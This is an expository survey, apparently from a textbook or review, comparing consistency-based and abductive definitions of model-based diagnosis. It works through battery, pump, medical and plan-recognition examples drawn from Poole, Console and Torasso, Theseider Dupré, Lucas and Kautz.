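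Even an irredundant hypothesis can be less probable than a redundant one. In the same example, the rare disorder together with one of the common ones is more likely than the rare disorder alone, although the rare one already covers both findings, because the common disorder is a much better cause of one of them. This doesn't contradict Poole's result that whenever some explanation is true, a minimal explanation is also true, because Poole defines explanations differently. For Peng and Reggia, a hypothesis states that the listed disorders are present and all others are absent, whereas Poole's explanations don't rule out the disorders they omit. If a patient has both disorders, the hypothesis "the rare disorder" is therefore true in Poole's sense but false in Peng and Reggia's.

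Removing unnecessary assumptions doesn't always settle how specific the remaining ones should be. Poole imagines a patient with a sore leg. A broken leg would explain it, and so would a broken tibia, since a broken tibia is a broken leg. Neither explanation contains a superfluous assumption. Poole calls one explanation *less presumptive* than another if the other implies it. By this measure the broken leg is preferable, and the soreness gives no reason to name a particular bone.

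Poole is less sure about a reader who borrows logic books and writes computer programs. The least presumptive explanation is that this person is interested in both logic and computer science. An interest in formal AI would imply both interests, and so explain both habits, but it assumes more. He thinks one could still argue that it is the better explanation, because finding the root cause may be better than giving the weakest explanation. The preference for weak assumptions also depends on choosing the list of hypotheses carefully. If the observation itself were on the list, it would be the least presumptive explanation, because every other explanation implies it.

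## What each definition requires the model to say

A model-builder has to write the list of hypotheses, among other things, to suit a particular definition of diagnosis. Abduction needs statements that lead from assumptions to observations, while consistency-based diagnosis needs statements that lead from observations to faults. For this reason Poole argued that there is no single logical definition of diagnosis. He considers the two definitions equally powerful, so he compares them by how naturally people can write down what they know. Listing truths about the domain isn't enough. According to Poole's *A Methodology for Using a Default and Abductive Reasoning System* (1989), the user has to program such a system to get the right answer.

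### Two batteries in series

In Poole's example, a normal battery gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts. Someone connects two batteries, b1 and b2, in series, so their voltages add up, and measures 1.456 volts across the pair. Two normal batteries would give more than 2.4 volts, so at least one is not normal.

The consistency version of the model contains three statements: a normal battery has some voltage between 1.2 and 1.6; no battery has two different voltages at once; and if the pair has voltage V, the voltages of the two batteries add up to V. The hypotheses are that b1 is normal and that b2 is normal. If b1 is normal, b2 must supply the rest of the 1.456 volts, between −0.144 and 0.256. That is below the normal range, so b2 is abnormal. By the same argument, if b2 is normal, b1 is abnormal. The minimal diagnoses are therefore {b1} and {b2}.

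Poole writes the series rule so that it goes from the voltage of the pair to the voltages of the individual batteries, because the reasoning starts from the reading. This rule is useless for abduction because it never yields a voltage for the pair. The abductive version reverses the rule, so that if the voltages of the two batteries add up to V, the pair has voltage V.

The hypotheses also have to change. Suppose a meter shows 1.403 volts across b1 alone. "b1 is normal" permits this reading but implies only that the voltage lies somewhere between 1.2 and 1.6. Poole therefore puts a voltage into the hypothesis. Let ok(B, V) mean that battery B is working normally and producing V volts, and ab(B, V) that B is broken and producing V volts. The model states what each implies:

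ok(B, V) → B has voltage V, and 1.2 < V < 1.6

ab(B, V) → B has voltage V, and either V ≤ 1.2 or V ≥ 1.6

Now ok(b1, 1.403) implies the reading of 1.403. For the pair, we need two hypotheses whose voltages add up to 1.456, and these fall into three classes:

- b1 is normal at some V1 between 1.2 and 1.6, and b2 is broken at 1.456 − V1 (for example, 1.3 and 0.156 volts).
- b2 is normal at some V2 between 1.2 and 1.6, and b1 is broken at 1.456 − V2.
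- Both are broken, with b2 at 1.456 − V1. Here V1 is at least 1.6, at most −0.144, or between 0.256 and 1.2 inclusive (for example, 0.728 volts each).

The consistency version leaves out the case of two broken batteries only because it has already applied a rule of parsimony. Poole considers it unfair to compare the two lists until we apply the same rule to both. If we prefer explanations with no unnecessary faults, the third class disappears, and both standards give a diagnosis of one broken battery.

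The rule for ab(B, V) uses "abnormal" in the narrower of Poole's two senses, "wrong in this case". The consistency-based version can use either sense, and with both it would diagnose "no fault" after a normal reading of the pair. This diagnosis means that both batteries are fine today only if "abnormal" has the narrower sense. That conclusion also depends on parsimony, because a battery that is too weak and one that is too strong could together give a normal reading.

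### Hypotheses that carry a value

Poole also answers McDermott's criticism of abduction by putting a value into the hypothesis. *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1987) describes McDermott's *A critique of pure reason* (1987) as a critique of the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. According to Poole, McDermott also claimed to have found fatal flaws in abductive reasoning. Poole replies that these problems arose because McDermott did not let hypotheses take parameters. To imply a particular voltage, the hypothesis "the battery is flat" needs a parameter, as in "the battery is flat and gives 0.7 volts."

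We choose the voltage in ok(b1, 1.403) to fit the reading, so the number alone explains nothing, and the hypothesis is no better supported than "b1 is normal". But the permitted range can rule a hypothesis out. For instance, ok(b1, 0.9) contradicts the model, so a normal battery cannot explain a reading of 0.9 volts. With parameters, abduction in effect tests whether any voltage in the permitted range would produce the reading, which is close to the consistency standard.

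Theseider Dupré reports that Cordier rejected parametrized hypotheses in 1998 because they may proliferate. Each of the three classes above does contain infinitely many explanations, but a model-builder needn't list them. Theseider Dupré values the method because it describes a whole class of faults concisely and still lets us reason about a single instance when necessary.

### Flat and shorted batteries

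So far, "broken" covers every abnormal voltage. Poole then adds two specific faults. A flat battery gives more than 0.3 volts and at most 1.2, and a shorted battery gives 0. The table shows how he writes these faults for each standard.

| | Consistency version | Abductive version |
|---|---|---|
| Series connection | If the pair has voltage V, the two voltages add up to V | If the two voltages add up to V, the pair has voltage V |
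| Flat | If a battery's voltage is above 0.3 and at most 1.2, it is flat | If a battery is flat at V, its voltage is V, which is above 0.3 and at most 1.2 |
| Shorted | If a battery's voltage is 0, it is shorted | If a battery is shorted, its voltage is 0 |
| Possible states | Every battery is normal, flat or shorted | No statement needed |
| Hypotheses | "Not flat" and "not shorted", for each battery | "Normal at V", "flat at V" and "shorted", for each battery |

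In the abductive version, a shorted battery contributes nothing, so the other must supply all 1.456 volts, which only a normal battery can do. Two flat batteries can also produce the reading, with b1 between 0.3 and 1.156 volts and b2 making up the rest. A normal battery and a flat one cannot, because together they give more than 1.5 volts. The diagnoses are therefore that b1 is shorted and b2 normal, that b2 is shorted and b1 normal, or that both are flat.

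The consistency version needs two more statements to reach the same result. If b1 is normal, b2 still has between −0.144 and 0.256 volts, so it is not normal. But we can't infer what is wrong with it from the rules for flat and shorted batteries, since its voltage might be 0.1, which neither rule covers. Poole therefore has to add the statement that every battery is normal, flat or shorted, which he calls the assumption of complete knowledge. With this statement, b2 must be flat or shorted. To exclude "flat", we also need a statement that Poole does not list, that a flat battery gives more than 0.3 volts. Then b2 must be shorted.

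The hypotheses in the consistency version have changed too. Poole assumes the absence of each fault, rather than "b1 is normal" and "b2 is normal", so that two flat batteries can be a diagnosis. A diagnosis keeps as many hypotheses as possible without contradiction. Under the old hypotheses, we could keep either one, which would make the other battery shorted, so we would never reach two flat batteries, which keeps neither. Under the new ones, we can assume that neither battery is shorted, but adding that either is not flat would cause a contradiction, which leaves both flat.

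### From symptoms to causes

The same difference in direction appears wherever a model links causes to symptoms. If c1 to cn are the possible causes of symptom s, abduction needs a separate rule for each cause:

c1 → s, …, cn → s

Consistency-based diagnosis needs a single statement that begins with the symptom, where ∨ means "or":

s → c1 ∨ … ∨ cn

This is a *closure*, a statement that the listed causes of an effect are the only ones. Replacing it with separate rules from the symptom to each cause would be a mistake. Poole shows this with an example from Judea Pearl in which either rain or a sprinkler makes the grass wet, and wet grass makes shoes wet. Suppose we learn that it rained last night. Rules from rain to wet grass, and from wet grass to the sprinkler, would lead us to conclude that the sprinkler was on. With the closure, the rain already accounts for the wet grass, so we can keep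 assuming that the sprinkler was off. The abductive version has no rule from wet grass to the sprinkler. The closure and abductive versions both still predict wet shoes.

A closure can show that at least one cause is present, but it cannot rule out a particular cause. Poole, in *Representing Diagnosis Knowledge* (1994), returns to his example of aching elbows and hands. Tennis elbow always makes the elbow ache, arthritis always makes the hands ache and sometimes the elbow too, and dishpan hands sometimes make the hands ache. If a patient has an aching elbow and painless hands, the closure for the elbow leaves tennis elbow or arthritis. We can exclude arthritis only because the model also states that arthritis always makes the hands ache.

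The consistency version therefore needs the rules from causes to symptoms that hold without exception, in addition to its closures. The missing statement about flat batteries was one of these rules. The abductive version already contains these strict rules and lists the others, such as "arthritis makes this elbow ache", as hypotheses. Poole proves that the two versions yield the same causes for this kind of causal model.

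The diagnoses may still differ in what else they assume. When only the elbow aches, the consistency-based diagnosis "tennis elbow" also assumes that the patient does not have dishpan hands, whereas the abductive explanation leaves this open. Poole criticizes the consistency standard for making assumptions irrelevant to the observation.

### A fault that nobody listed

Suppose we discover that small batteries, which give more than 0.5 and at most 0.8 volts, sometimes end up in the circuit by mistake. In the abductive version, we only add the hypothesis small(B, V) and one rule giving its voltage range. With the pair still at 1.456 volts, the three earlier diagnoses remain, and there are three new ones: b1 is small and b2 flat, b1 is flat and b2 small, or both are small.

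In the consistency version, the discovery contradicts the model. Under the old rule, any battery at 0.7 volts is flat, and the complete-knowledge statement excludes small batteries. We have to add "small" to the list of possible states and rewrite the rule so that a voltage between 0.5 and 0.8 means "flat or small", while the rest of the old range still means "flat". Poole argues that people are more likely to know the symptoms of a disease than all the possible causes of a symptom, and that each addition to a consistency-based model requires debugging the existing model.

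He also objects that the complete-knowledge statement is usually false, and that the model-builder knows this. An abductive model doesn't contain that statement. If users read the list of abductive diagnoses as all the possible problems, they are assuming the model is complete, but the model remains true.

This makes an abductive model easier to extend, but it can still give wrong diagnoses when a fault is missing from the model. If both batteries are small, at 0.728 volts each, the old abductive model diagnoses either two flat batteries or one shorted battery, as the old consistency-based model does. Nothing in either case shows that all the diagnoses are wrong.

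Adding a catch-all can also make the complete-knowledge statement true. In *Representing Diagnosis Knowledge*, Poole suggests that if the listed causes of a symptom are not exhaustive, the model-builder should invent another, "the symptom occurred for another reason". De Kleer and Williams do something similar for components in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989). Their program Sherlock, a successor to the General Diagnostic Engine, gives every component an "unknown" mode that makes no predictions. They report that earlier programs responded to unforeseen faults by taking useless measurements or giving up. Sherlock can still locate the faulty component and report that it is behaving in an unknown way.

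The conclusions are weaker as a result. If b1 is normal, we can now infer only that b2 is shorted or in its unknown mode. No reading can contradict the unknown mode, so de Kleer and Williams use probabilities to favor the known faults over it.

In abduction, an unknown mode that makes no predictions would be useless because it could never imply a reading. The unknown mode must therefore include a value, as ab(B, V) did. Poole recommends starting with such a hypothesis when nobody knows how a device fails and removing it once experience has shown which faults occur.

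### What counts as the observation

The observation takes a different form under each standard. When Poole's device receives a 4 and puts out a 16, the observation under the consistency standard must be "there was a 4 on the left and a 16 on the right". The conditional "if there is a 4 on the left, there is a 16 on the right" would be too weak, because it is true whenever there is no 4. A model that predicts 12 for an input of 4 would contradict the conditional only if the model also contained the fact that the input was 4.

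Abduction needs the conditional form, unless "there is a 4 on the left" is itself one of the hypotheses. Poole informally asked colleagues which form they found more natural, hoping the answers might show which view of diagnosis was more natural. The results were inconclusive, except that everyone denied that the opposing view was sensible. The choice of form doesn't matter when the input is treated as context, as in Theseider Dupré's definitions.

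Measurement error also takes a different form under each standard. In the consistency version, a reading implies that the true voltage lies within a certain distance of it. In the abductive version, the error is a hypothesis with a value, and the true voltage plus the error implies the reading. Allowing for error can change the diagnosis. If the meter may be wrong by up to 0.05 volts, the reading of 1.456 could also come from a normal battery and a flat one, which together give just over 1.5 volts. This requires only one fault, so a rule of parsimony would rank it above two flat batteries.

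### Observations that nobody anticipated

Suppose the technician also notices that b1 is hot, and the model contains nothing about temperature. In the abductive version, no set of hypotheses implies that b1 is hot, so the combined observations have no diagnosis, even though the voltage alone had one. In the consistency version, the heat contradicts nothing in the model, so the diagnoses don't change.

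Poole presents this as a general difference between the standards and criticizes both. Abduction fails altogether when the model-builder did not anticipate an observation. One could let the program assume any observation that has no other explanation, but he calls such techniques ad hoc and unsatisfying. Consistency-based diagnosis ignores the unanticipated observation, so it cannot detect that the model fails to explain it. Ignoring the heat may be harmless when looking for a faulty battery, but if the aim is to learn whether the model accounts for everything observed, abduction's failure is more informative.

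The difference depends on the model omitting heat entirely. Suppose the model-builder had included heat as a symptom but listed no causes for it. The closure would then imply that batteries are never hot, because it requires a hot battery to have one of the listed causes of heat. The technician's observation would contradict the model, so neither standard would give a diagnosis.

An observation can also be unexpected even when the model covers the quantity measured. If a meter shows 0.1 volts across b1 alone, there is no abductive diagnosis, because 0.1 is outside the ranges for normal and flat batteries and a shorted battery gives exactly 0. If the model describes only normal batteries, the consistency-based diagnosis is that b1 is abnormal. If the model also includes the voltages of flat and shorted batteries and rules out other possibilities, the reading contradicts every assignment, so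 there is no consistency-based diagnosis either.

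## The spectrum between the two, and when they agree

When the technician noticed that a battery was hot, the consistency-based diagnoses stayed the same and the abductive ones disappeared. Neither result is quite what the technician needs. The model describes voltages in detail, so a good diagnosis should imply the measured voltage. But the model contains nothing about heat, so the diagnosis should only have to be consistent with the battery being hot. *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis* (Console and Torasso, 1991) allows this by requiring every observation to be consistent with the diagnosis, and the observations in a chosen subset, OBS+, to also follow from it. The result is consistency-based diagnosis when OBS+ is empty and abductive diagnosis when OBS+ contains every observation.

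Console and Torasso argue that most definitions then in the literature fit into this scheme. Poole had already considered a continuum in 1989, but his ran from knowledge of how components normally work to knowledge of how they fail. In Console and Torasso's scheme, we can keep the model fixed and vary what a diagnosis has to achieve. Later papers often mention only the two ends. *Integrating multiple observation sets into consistency-based diagnosis* (2021), for example, introduces model-based diagnosis as having two flavors.

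### Overlap and inclusion

Theseider Dupré restates the scheme so that it applies to any kind of model, including sets of equations. This matters in practice because the models people use are almost never logical theories, as Struss (2008) points out in *Model-based Problem Solving*.

The restatement starts from a mode assignment F, which gives every component one mode. In a given context, F predicts a set S of values for a quantity p if the model implies that p has one of the values in S, and doesn't imply this for any smaller set. In logical notation, with CXT for the context, F predicts {v1, …, vn} if

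MODEL ∪ F ∪ CXT ⊨ p(v1) ∨ … ∨ p(vn)

and this no longer holds when we drop any of the values. S has to be as small as possible because a model that implies "the flow is low" also implies "the flow is low or normal". If the model is a set of equations, S contains the values that p takes in their solutions. If F implies nothing about p, then S contains every value p could have.

An observation is also a set of values, O. An exact reading contains one value, and a vague one contains several. The two tests are then:

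- S is consistent with O if they overlap, that is, if S ∩ O ≠ ∅.
- S implies O if S lies inside O, that is, if S ⊆ O.

For an exact reading v, the overlap test requires v to be one of the predicted values, and the inclusion test requires it to be the only one. S is never empty, so a prediction that lies inside O also overlaps it. An empty S would lie inside every O, just as contradictory assumptions in logic entail every statement. A diagnosis is a mode assignment whose predictions overlap every observation and lie inside every observation in OBS+.

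The overlap test is weaker than logical consistency if we apply it to one quantity at a time. In the full adder, if both outputs were 1, together they would contradict the diagnosis {X1}, but each would overlap its own prediction, because an abnormal X1 allows either value for the sum and either value for the carry. To get the same diagnoses as Reiter, we would have to treat the pair of outputs as a single quantity with four possible values. The inclusion test doesn't have this problem, because assumptions that entail each of two observations also entail both.

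### A pump with low flow and a loud noise

Suppose a pump is running and has water to draw, but its flow is low and it is loud. The pump is the only component, and the model gives it four modes. A normal pump has normal flow and is quiet. A leaking pump has low flow and may be quiet or loud, while a blocked pump has low flow and is always loud. The "unknown fault" mode predicts nothing, so it allows any flow and any noise. The last three columns of the table each show which modes are diagnoses for a given choice of OBS+.

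| Mode | Predicted flow | Predicted noise | OBS+ empty | OBS+ = flow | OBS+ = flow and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quiet | No | No | No |
| Leaking | Low | Quiet or loud | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blocked | Low | Loud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown fault | Normal or low | Quiet or loud | Yes | No | No |

With OBS+ empty, we can reject only the normal mode, because it contradicts both readings. If the diagnosis must also imply the low flow, we can reject "unknown fault" too, because it allows normal flow. If it must imply the noise as well, we can also reject "leaking", because a leaking pump can be quiet.

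Adding observations to OBS+ adds conditions and relaxes none, so if one choice of OBS+ contains another, every diagnosis under the larger choice is also a diagnosis under the smaller. Console and Torasso can therefore compare definitions by how restrictive they are.

Some choices of OBS+ cannot be ranked by strictness, so the spectrum is not a single line. With two observations there is a fourth choice, in which OBS+ contains only the noise. In this example it leaves only "blocked", so requiring the flow as well changes nothing. Suppose the model also has a worn-bearing mode, in which the pump is always loud but the flow may be normal or low. If only the flow must follow, the diagnoses are "leaking" and "blocked". If only the noise must follow, they are "blocked" and "worn bearing". Neither list contains the other, so neither requirement is stricter.

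The causal theory that Console and colleagues published in 1989 already lies between the two ends, if we count the absence of a finding as an observation. Its covering condition requires a solution to entail only the findings that are present. Without a closure, a solution could not entail the absences too, because the theory's rules lead from causes to findings that are present and never imply that a finding is absent.

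Lucas describes a related choice, in which OBS+ contains all the abnormal findings and none of the normal ones. Suppose the technician also notes that the pump's motor is at its normal temperature. A diagnosis then has to imply the low flow and the noise, but not the normal temperature. It still can't contradict the temperature reading, so it can't include a fault that would overheat the motor.

Lucas also points out that an empty OBS+ does not by itself turn a causal theory of disease into Reiter's theory. The acceptance condition is the same, but the rules must change. Causal rules lead from a disorder to a symptom, whereas Reiter's kind of diagnosis needs rules that lead from a component's normal state to what we observe when the component works. Moving from one end of the spectrum to the other may therefore require rewriting the model as well as changing OBS+.

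### Which observations should be covered

Theseider Dupré reports that Console and Torasso's guidelines for choosing OBS+ depend on whether the model is complete. Under these guidelines, an observation must follow from the diagnosis only if the model includes all possible explanations of that observation. Otherwise, the diagnosis only has to be consistent with it.

To see why, suppose the pump is leaking and the noise comes from a loose bracket that is not in the model. If the diagnosis must imply the noise, we have to blame the noise on a fault in the model, and the only diagnosis left is "blocked", which is false. If the diagnosis must imply only the flow, "leaking" remains a diagnosis along with "blocked". The technician then has two possibilities to check instead of one, but the correct one is among them.

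The guideline therefore protects the technician from a false diagnosis but makes the list longer. When OBS+ is empty, the list always includes "unknown fault", because this mode, like the unknown mode in Sherlock, makes no predictions.

The choice also depends on the task. Struss uses consistency and entailment to formalize several engineering tasks besides diagnosis. A finished design should entail the specified behavior, because consistency would show only that the product might work. Early in the design process, before engineers have chosen all the parts, consistency may be the only available check, but it can already rule out some designs.

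Another of Struss's tasks is to find out what happens if a component fails, for instance while an aircraft is landing. Engineers can ask whether the failure entails a dangerous effect, such as the landing gear not extending, or only whether the failure allows it. Here the weaker relation is more cautious because it flags more failures.

### When the choice makes no difference

A model is fully predictive if, for every context and mode assignment, it predicts exactly one value for each observable quantity. Theseider Dupré proves that the choice of OBS+ is irrelevant for such a model.

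Let F be a mode assignment that is consistent with all the observations. Take any observation O, and let S be the set of values that F predicts for the same quantity. Because the model is fully predictive, S contains a single value. S overlaps O, so that value is in O and F implies the observation. The same argument works for every observation, so F is a diagnosis whatever OBS+ contains. An assignment that is inconsistent with some observation is never a diagnosis, so every choice of OBS+ gives the same diagnoses.

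For a particular set of readings, the proof works even if the model isn't fully predictive, as long as every assignment that passes the overlap test predicts a single value for each quantity we measured. For example, if we remove "unknown fault" from the pump model and record only the flow, both standards give "leaking" and "blocked", even though the model still doesn't determine how loud a leak is.

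For the full adder, whether the two standards agree depends on how broken gates are modeled. Under the original model, none of the 22 consistent assignments implies the two wrong outputs, because the broken gates might all happen to give the right values. If broken gates instead always output the opposite of the correct value, each assignment predicts exactly one sum and one carry, so the eight assignments that remain consistent also imply the wrong outputs.

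We can make the pump model fully predictive by removing "unknown fault" and specifying how a leaking pump sounds. If we assume that leaks are always quiet, the only diagnosis is "blocked". If we assume that they are always loud, the diagnoses are "leaking" and "blocked". Neither result depends on the choice of OBS+, so the two standards agree under each assumption, but on different diagnoses. If some real leaks are quiet and others loud, both models are wrong about some pumps, and we can't detect this from the agreement between the standards.

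A model can hardly be fully predictive about real-valued quantities. For example, the flat battery's mode covered a range of voltages. Theseider Dupré considers full predictiveness more sensible for digital circuits, where each value is 0 or 1, and for coarse scales such as "low" and "normal". He assumes that the system itself behaves deterministically as long as it stays in one mode. When a mode has several possible outcomes, he attributes this to the model, whose builder either lacked the relevant knowledge or left out detail for convenience.

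### Closure turns abduction into deduction

The standards can also agree when a cause has no definite effect, provided that the model lists all the causes. Suppose low flow has two possible causes, a leak and a blockage, which may now occur together:

leak → low flow

blockage → low flow

If the flow is low, abduction gives two minimal explanations, the leak and the blockage. Deduction gives nothing, because these rules don't exclude other causes. We therefore add the closure

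low flow → leak ∨ blockage

Now the model and the observation entail "leak or blockage", which is what we get by joining the two abductive explanations with "or".

Together, the rules and the closure mean that the flow is low if and only if there is a leak or a blockage. Keith Clark introduced this step in 1978 for logic programs, and logicians call the result the *completion* of the original rules. Kurt Konolige and the Turin group of Console, Theseider Dupré and Torasso both connected abduction with deduction in this way. Both presented their work at the same Stanford symposium in March 1990 (O'Rorke, 1990, *Working Notes of the 1990 Spring Symposium on Automated Abduction*).

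Lucas presents the Turin group's theorem with his model of influenza and sport. As before, let α be the literal that allows influenza to cause muscle pain, and let β be the one that allows fever to cause chills. With ↔ for "if and only if", the completed model is:

fever ↔ influenza

thirst ↔ fever

muscle pain ↔ (influenza ∧ α) ∨ sport

chills ↔ fever ∧ β

The patient is thirsty and has muscle pain but no chills. The thirst implies fever, which implies influenza. The muscle pain implies that α is true or that the patient has done sport. Since there is a fever but no chills, β must be false. Everything that we can deduce about the root causes and the assumption literals is therefore contained in one formula:

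influenza ∧ (α ∨ sport) ∧ ¬β

The theorem states that a set of assumptions is an abductive solution exactly when this formula is true with everything in the set true and every other possible assumption false. The three such sets are influenza with α, influenza with sport, and influenza with both, which are the same solutions that abduction gave for this patient. Lucas prints the formula without ¬β, but the theorem fails without it, because influenza with both α and β would then satisfy the formula, although it predicts chills.

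Poole's proof that the two kinds of model give the same causes shows why closure has this effect. He orders the causes and symptoms so that causes come before their effects, and starts with the last symptom that needs explaining. Abduction replaces this symptom with one of its possible causes, while the closure replaces it with all of them, joined by "or". If some of these causes have causes of their own, the replacement continues until only base causes remain. Both methods then use the same facts to discard combinations that cannot occur.

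We must not close the base causes. No rule in the model leads to influenza, so closing influenza would mean that nobody ever has it. Poole also notes that the result is usually not a full "if and only if". If a leak only sometimes makes the pump loud, it still belongs in the closure for the noise, but the model can't include a rule that a leak always makes the pump loud.

The proof also assumes there are no causal loops. In Poole's example, stress makes a person inefficient, and inefficiency causes more stress. Suppose a deadline can also cause stress and is the only base cause. If we observe inefficiency, abduction explains it by the deadline. From inefficiency, its closure lets us infer stress, and the closure for stress then gives us "a deadline or inefficiency". The inefficiency we observed already makes this true, so we can't deduce that there was a deadline. Poole's solution is to treat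 stress at different times as different propositions. Yesterday's stress may then cause today's inefficiency, which may cause tomorrow's stress, without forming a loop.

The two approaches also differ when the model itself implies something about the base causes. Suppose we know, before taking any readings, that the pump has a leak or a blockage. Abduction has no observation to explain, so its diagnosis is the empty set. Consistency-based diagnosis doesn't distinguish background knowledge from observations, so it gives two diagnoses, the leak and the blockage. Poole's theorem excludes such models, and he leaves open how, or why, someone might want to exploit the difference.

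Konolige (1992), in *Abduction Vs. Closure In Causal Theories*, adds closures and then minimizes causation, assuming no more causes than necessary. For the pump, the closure alone allows a leak and a blockage together, while minimization leaves one or the other. Konolige concludes that this method is "strictly stronger" than abduction but requires full knowledge of causation in the domain. With the closure, we can conclude that the pump has a leak or a blockage, whereas abduction only offers them as possible explanations. But that conclusion is false if the flow is low because someone has half closed a valve.

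Preist, Eshghi and Bertolino (1994), in *Consistency-based and abductive diagnoses as generalised stable models*, use a modeling language with *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false if it cannot be derived. They argue that this blurs the distinction between abductive and consistency-based diagnosis, and they use a single inference procedure for both. The closure results make their argument plausible, since Clark devised completion to give negation as failure a logical meaning.

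### Complete about effects, or complete about causes

The full-prediction proof and the closure results rely on different kinds of completeness. Theseider Dupré calls a model *forward complete* if it unambiguously specifies all the consequences of every assumption, and *backward complete* if it includes every possible explanation of the observations. A model can have either property without the other.

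Without the "unknown fault" mode, the pump model in which leaks are always quiet and blockages always loud is forward complete, but it is not backward complete if it omits worn bearings. If a worn bearing makes the pump loud but leaves the flow normal, the observations contradict all three modes, so neither standard gives a diagnosis and the technician learns that the model is missing something. If the bearing also reduces the flow, both standards give "blocked", and the technician has no sign that the model is incomplete.

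Now suppose that leaks and blockages are the only causes of a loud noise, and the model includes this fact, but leaks are only sometimes loud. The model is backward complete for the noise but not forward complete. Under Console and Torasso's guideline, we then put the noise in OBS+. With the modes in the table, this makes us reject "leaking", even though the model lists leaks as a cause of the noise.

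So a full list of causes justifies the inclusion test only if those causes can also imply the effect. In the abductive models of Poole and of Console and colleagues they can, because a diagnosis may assume that this particular leak makes this pump loud. A leak can then explain the noise again, and both a leak and a blockage are acceptable under either standard. The guideline works for models that allow such assumptions, but it can mislead someone who applies it to a plain table of modes and predictions.

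If a fully predictive model also has a complete list of modes, the closure already follows from the model, so we don't need to add it. Each mode predicts either the observed value or a different one, and the observation rules out those that predict a different one. Since the list is complete, one of the remaining modes must be the true one. In the model with quiet leaks and loud blockages, for example, "if the pump is loud, it is blocked" follows from the descriptions of the three modes and the statement that there are no others.

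### Other relations, and time

In Console and Torasso's scheme, the main choice is which observations to put in OBS+. Ten Teije and van Harmelen (1994), in *An extended spectrum of logical definitions for diagnostic systems*, propose a more general definition with six parameters, and claim that it can describe many very different diagnostic systems. In Lucas's account, their extension leaves open which relation counts as covering and which counts as consistency. Covering could still mean entailment, for instance, or an approximation of it. We can also choose freely which observations a diagnosis must cover and which it must be consistent with. Lucas finds this more flexible than the original spectrum, but warns that suitable relations are hard to define.

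His own 1996 framework shows what another relation might look like. It uses a function that gives the expected findings for each set of disorders. One way to apply it is to accept a disorder if all its expected findings have been observed, which reverses the covering condition. Suppose a fever leads us to expect thirst and sweating, and a patient has both but is also short of breath. The fever fails the covering condition because it doesn't cover the shortness of breath, but it passes the reversed one as an explanation of part of what we observe.

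The function also allows one disorder to suppress the effects of another. A lung infection normally causes fever, but Lucas notes that there is usually no fever if the patient also has Cushing's disease, a hormonal disorder. The causal rules of Console and colleagues cannot express this, because in ordinary logic an additional assumption never removes a consequence. Theseider Dupré's version of the spectrum can, because a mode assignment covers every component, so infection with Cushing's disease and infection without it are different assignments and can have different predictions.

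None of these definitions deals with time, although most systems change as they run. It may matter to a technician whether the pump became loud before or after the flow fell. *A spectrum of definitions for temporal model-based diagnosis* (Brusoni, Console and colleagues, 1998) extends the approach to such cases. It gives general definitions of a diagnostic problem and an explanation, and finds that time introduces different parameters. Different choices for these parameters correspond to different approaches in the literature, which the paper classifies to help readers choose one for an application.

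The difference between overlap and inclusion also arises in temporal models. According to Theseider Dupré, the model entails the observation only if the time of the cause uniquely determines the time of the effect. Suppose a leak always reduces the flow within an hour. If a leak began at 9:00 and the flow fell at 9:40, the drop is consistent with the leak, but the leak does not entail that it would happen at 9:40.

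## Explaining an observation the model does not entail

Most technicians would accept the leak as the explanation for the drop in flow, even though the leak does not entail that the drop would come at 9:40. The more precisely we describe an observation, the harder it is for anything in the model to entail it, so the abductive standard may reject explanations that seem good.

Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, raises this problem for programs that infer people's plans from their actions. Suppose the program is given the fact that people get food by buying it at a supermarket, and the observation that someone is walking to the A&P on Franklin Street. The plan to get food entails going to some supermarket, but not to this one. We could leave a blank in the plan for the supermarket's name and fill it in later, much as Poole put a voltage into the hypothesis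 about a battery. But the plan would still not entail that the person walks instead of driving. We could also add an assumption about walking, but Kautz objects that we would then have to allow almost any kind of assumption while still excluding those that trivially imply the observation. He mentions a program by Hobbs and Stickel that gives each kind of assumption a numerical penalty and looks for the explanation with the lowest combined penalty. It remained an open question how to generate the penalties and what justifies combining them.

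Kautz instead uses a closure and reasons from the action to the plan. If getting food is the only listed plan that includes a trip to a supermarket, the trip to the A&P implies that the person is getting food. Nothing has to imply that the person would choose the A&P or walk there.

In Kautz's example, the listed plans are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check. If someone gets a gun, the closure implies hunting or robbery. If the same person then goes to a bank, the closure still allows a hunting trip combined with a cashed check. Kautz therefore assumes that all the observed actions belong to one plan unless there is reason to think otherwise, which leaves robbery. If we know there is no robbery, the conclusion changes to hunting and cashing a check. The method depends on a complete list of plans, and it identifies the plan without explaining details such as why the shopper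 walked.

### A pump fault and a control system

Theseider Dupré describes a case in which the model entails almost nothing about what happens next. A pump fills a tank, and a control system regulates the outflow. The model tracks only whether each quantity is above, below or equal to the value it would have if everything worked. Let Δin and Δout be the deviations of the inflow and the outflow from those values. The deviation of the level then changes at the rate

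Δin − Δout,

but the model keeps only the signs of these quantities.

A pump fault makes Δin negative, so the level starts to drop below its normal course. The control system reacts by reducing the outflow, which makes Δout negative as well. One negative number minus another can be negative, zero or positive. Suppose the inflow is down by 3 liters a minute. If the outflow is down by 2, the shortfall in the tank keeps growing; if it is down by 3, the shortfall stays the same; and if it is down by 5, the shortfall shrinks. Δin and Δout are negative in all three cases, so the pump fault is consistent with every later trend but entails none of them. It therefore counts as a diagnosis only under the consistency standard.

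Theseider Dupré keeps the abductive standard and adds an assumption. If the shortfall begins to shrink, the least presumptive assumption that predicts this is that the outflow has fallen by more than the inflow, which means the control system is compensating for the fault. This doesn't require exact figures. Whenever two opposing influences make the outcome ambiguous, the model-builder can provide three such assumptions: that the first influence is stronger, that the second is, or that they are equal.

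According to the model, the level recovers exactly when this assumption is true, so we have assumed no more than we needed. The assumption entails the recovery even without the pump fault, but the fault is still part of the explanation because it entails the earlier drop, to which the control system reacted. We can also test the assumption by measuring the outflow separately. If flow meters showed that the outflow had fallen by less than the inflow, something outside the model would have to be raising the level.

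A catch-all condition requires less knowledge. Theseider Dupré takes the idea from a 1993 paper by Hobbs and colleagues on interpreting language. Suppose we want to explain why a certain fluid is lubricating oil, but our assumptions entail only that it is a fluid. We can write

fluid(x) ∧ etc(x) ↔ lube-oil(x),

where etc(x) stands for whatever distinguishes lubricating oil from other fluids. If we assume etc for this fluid, it follows that the fluid is lubricating oil. The same device would turn "some supermarket" into "the A&P on Franklin Street".

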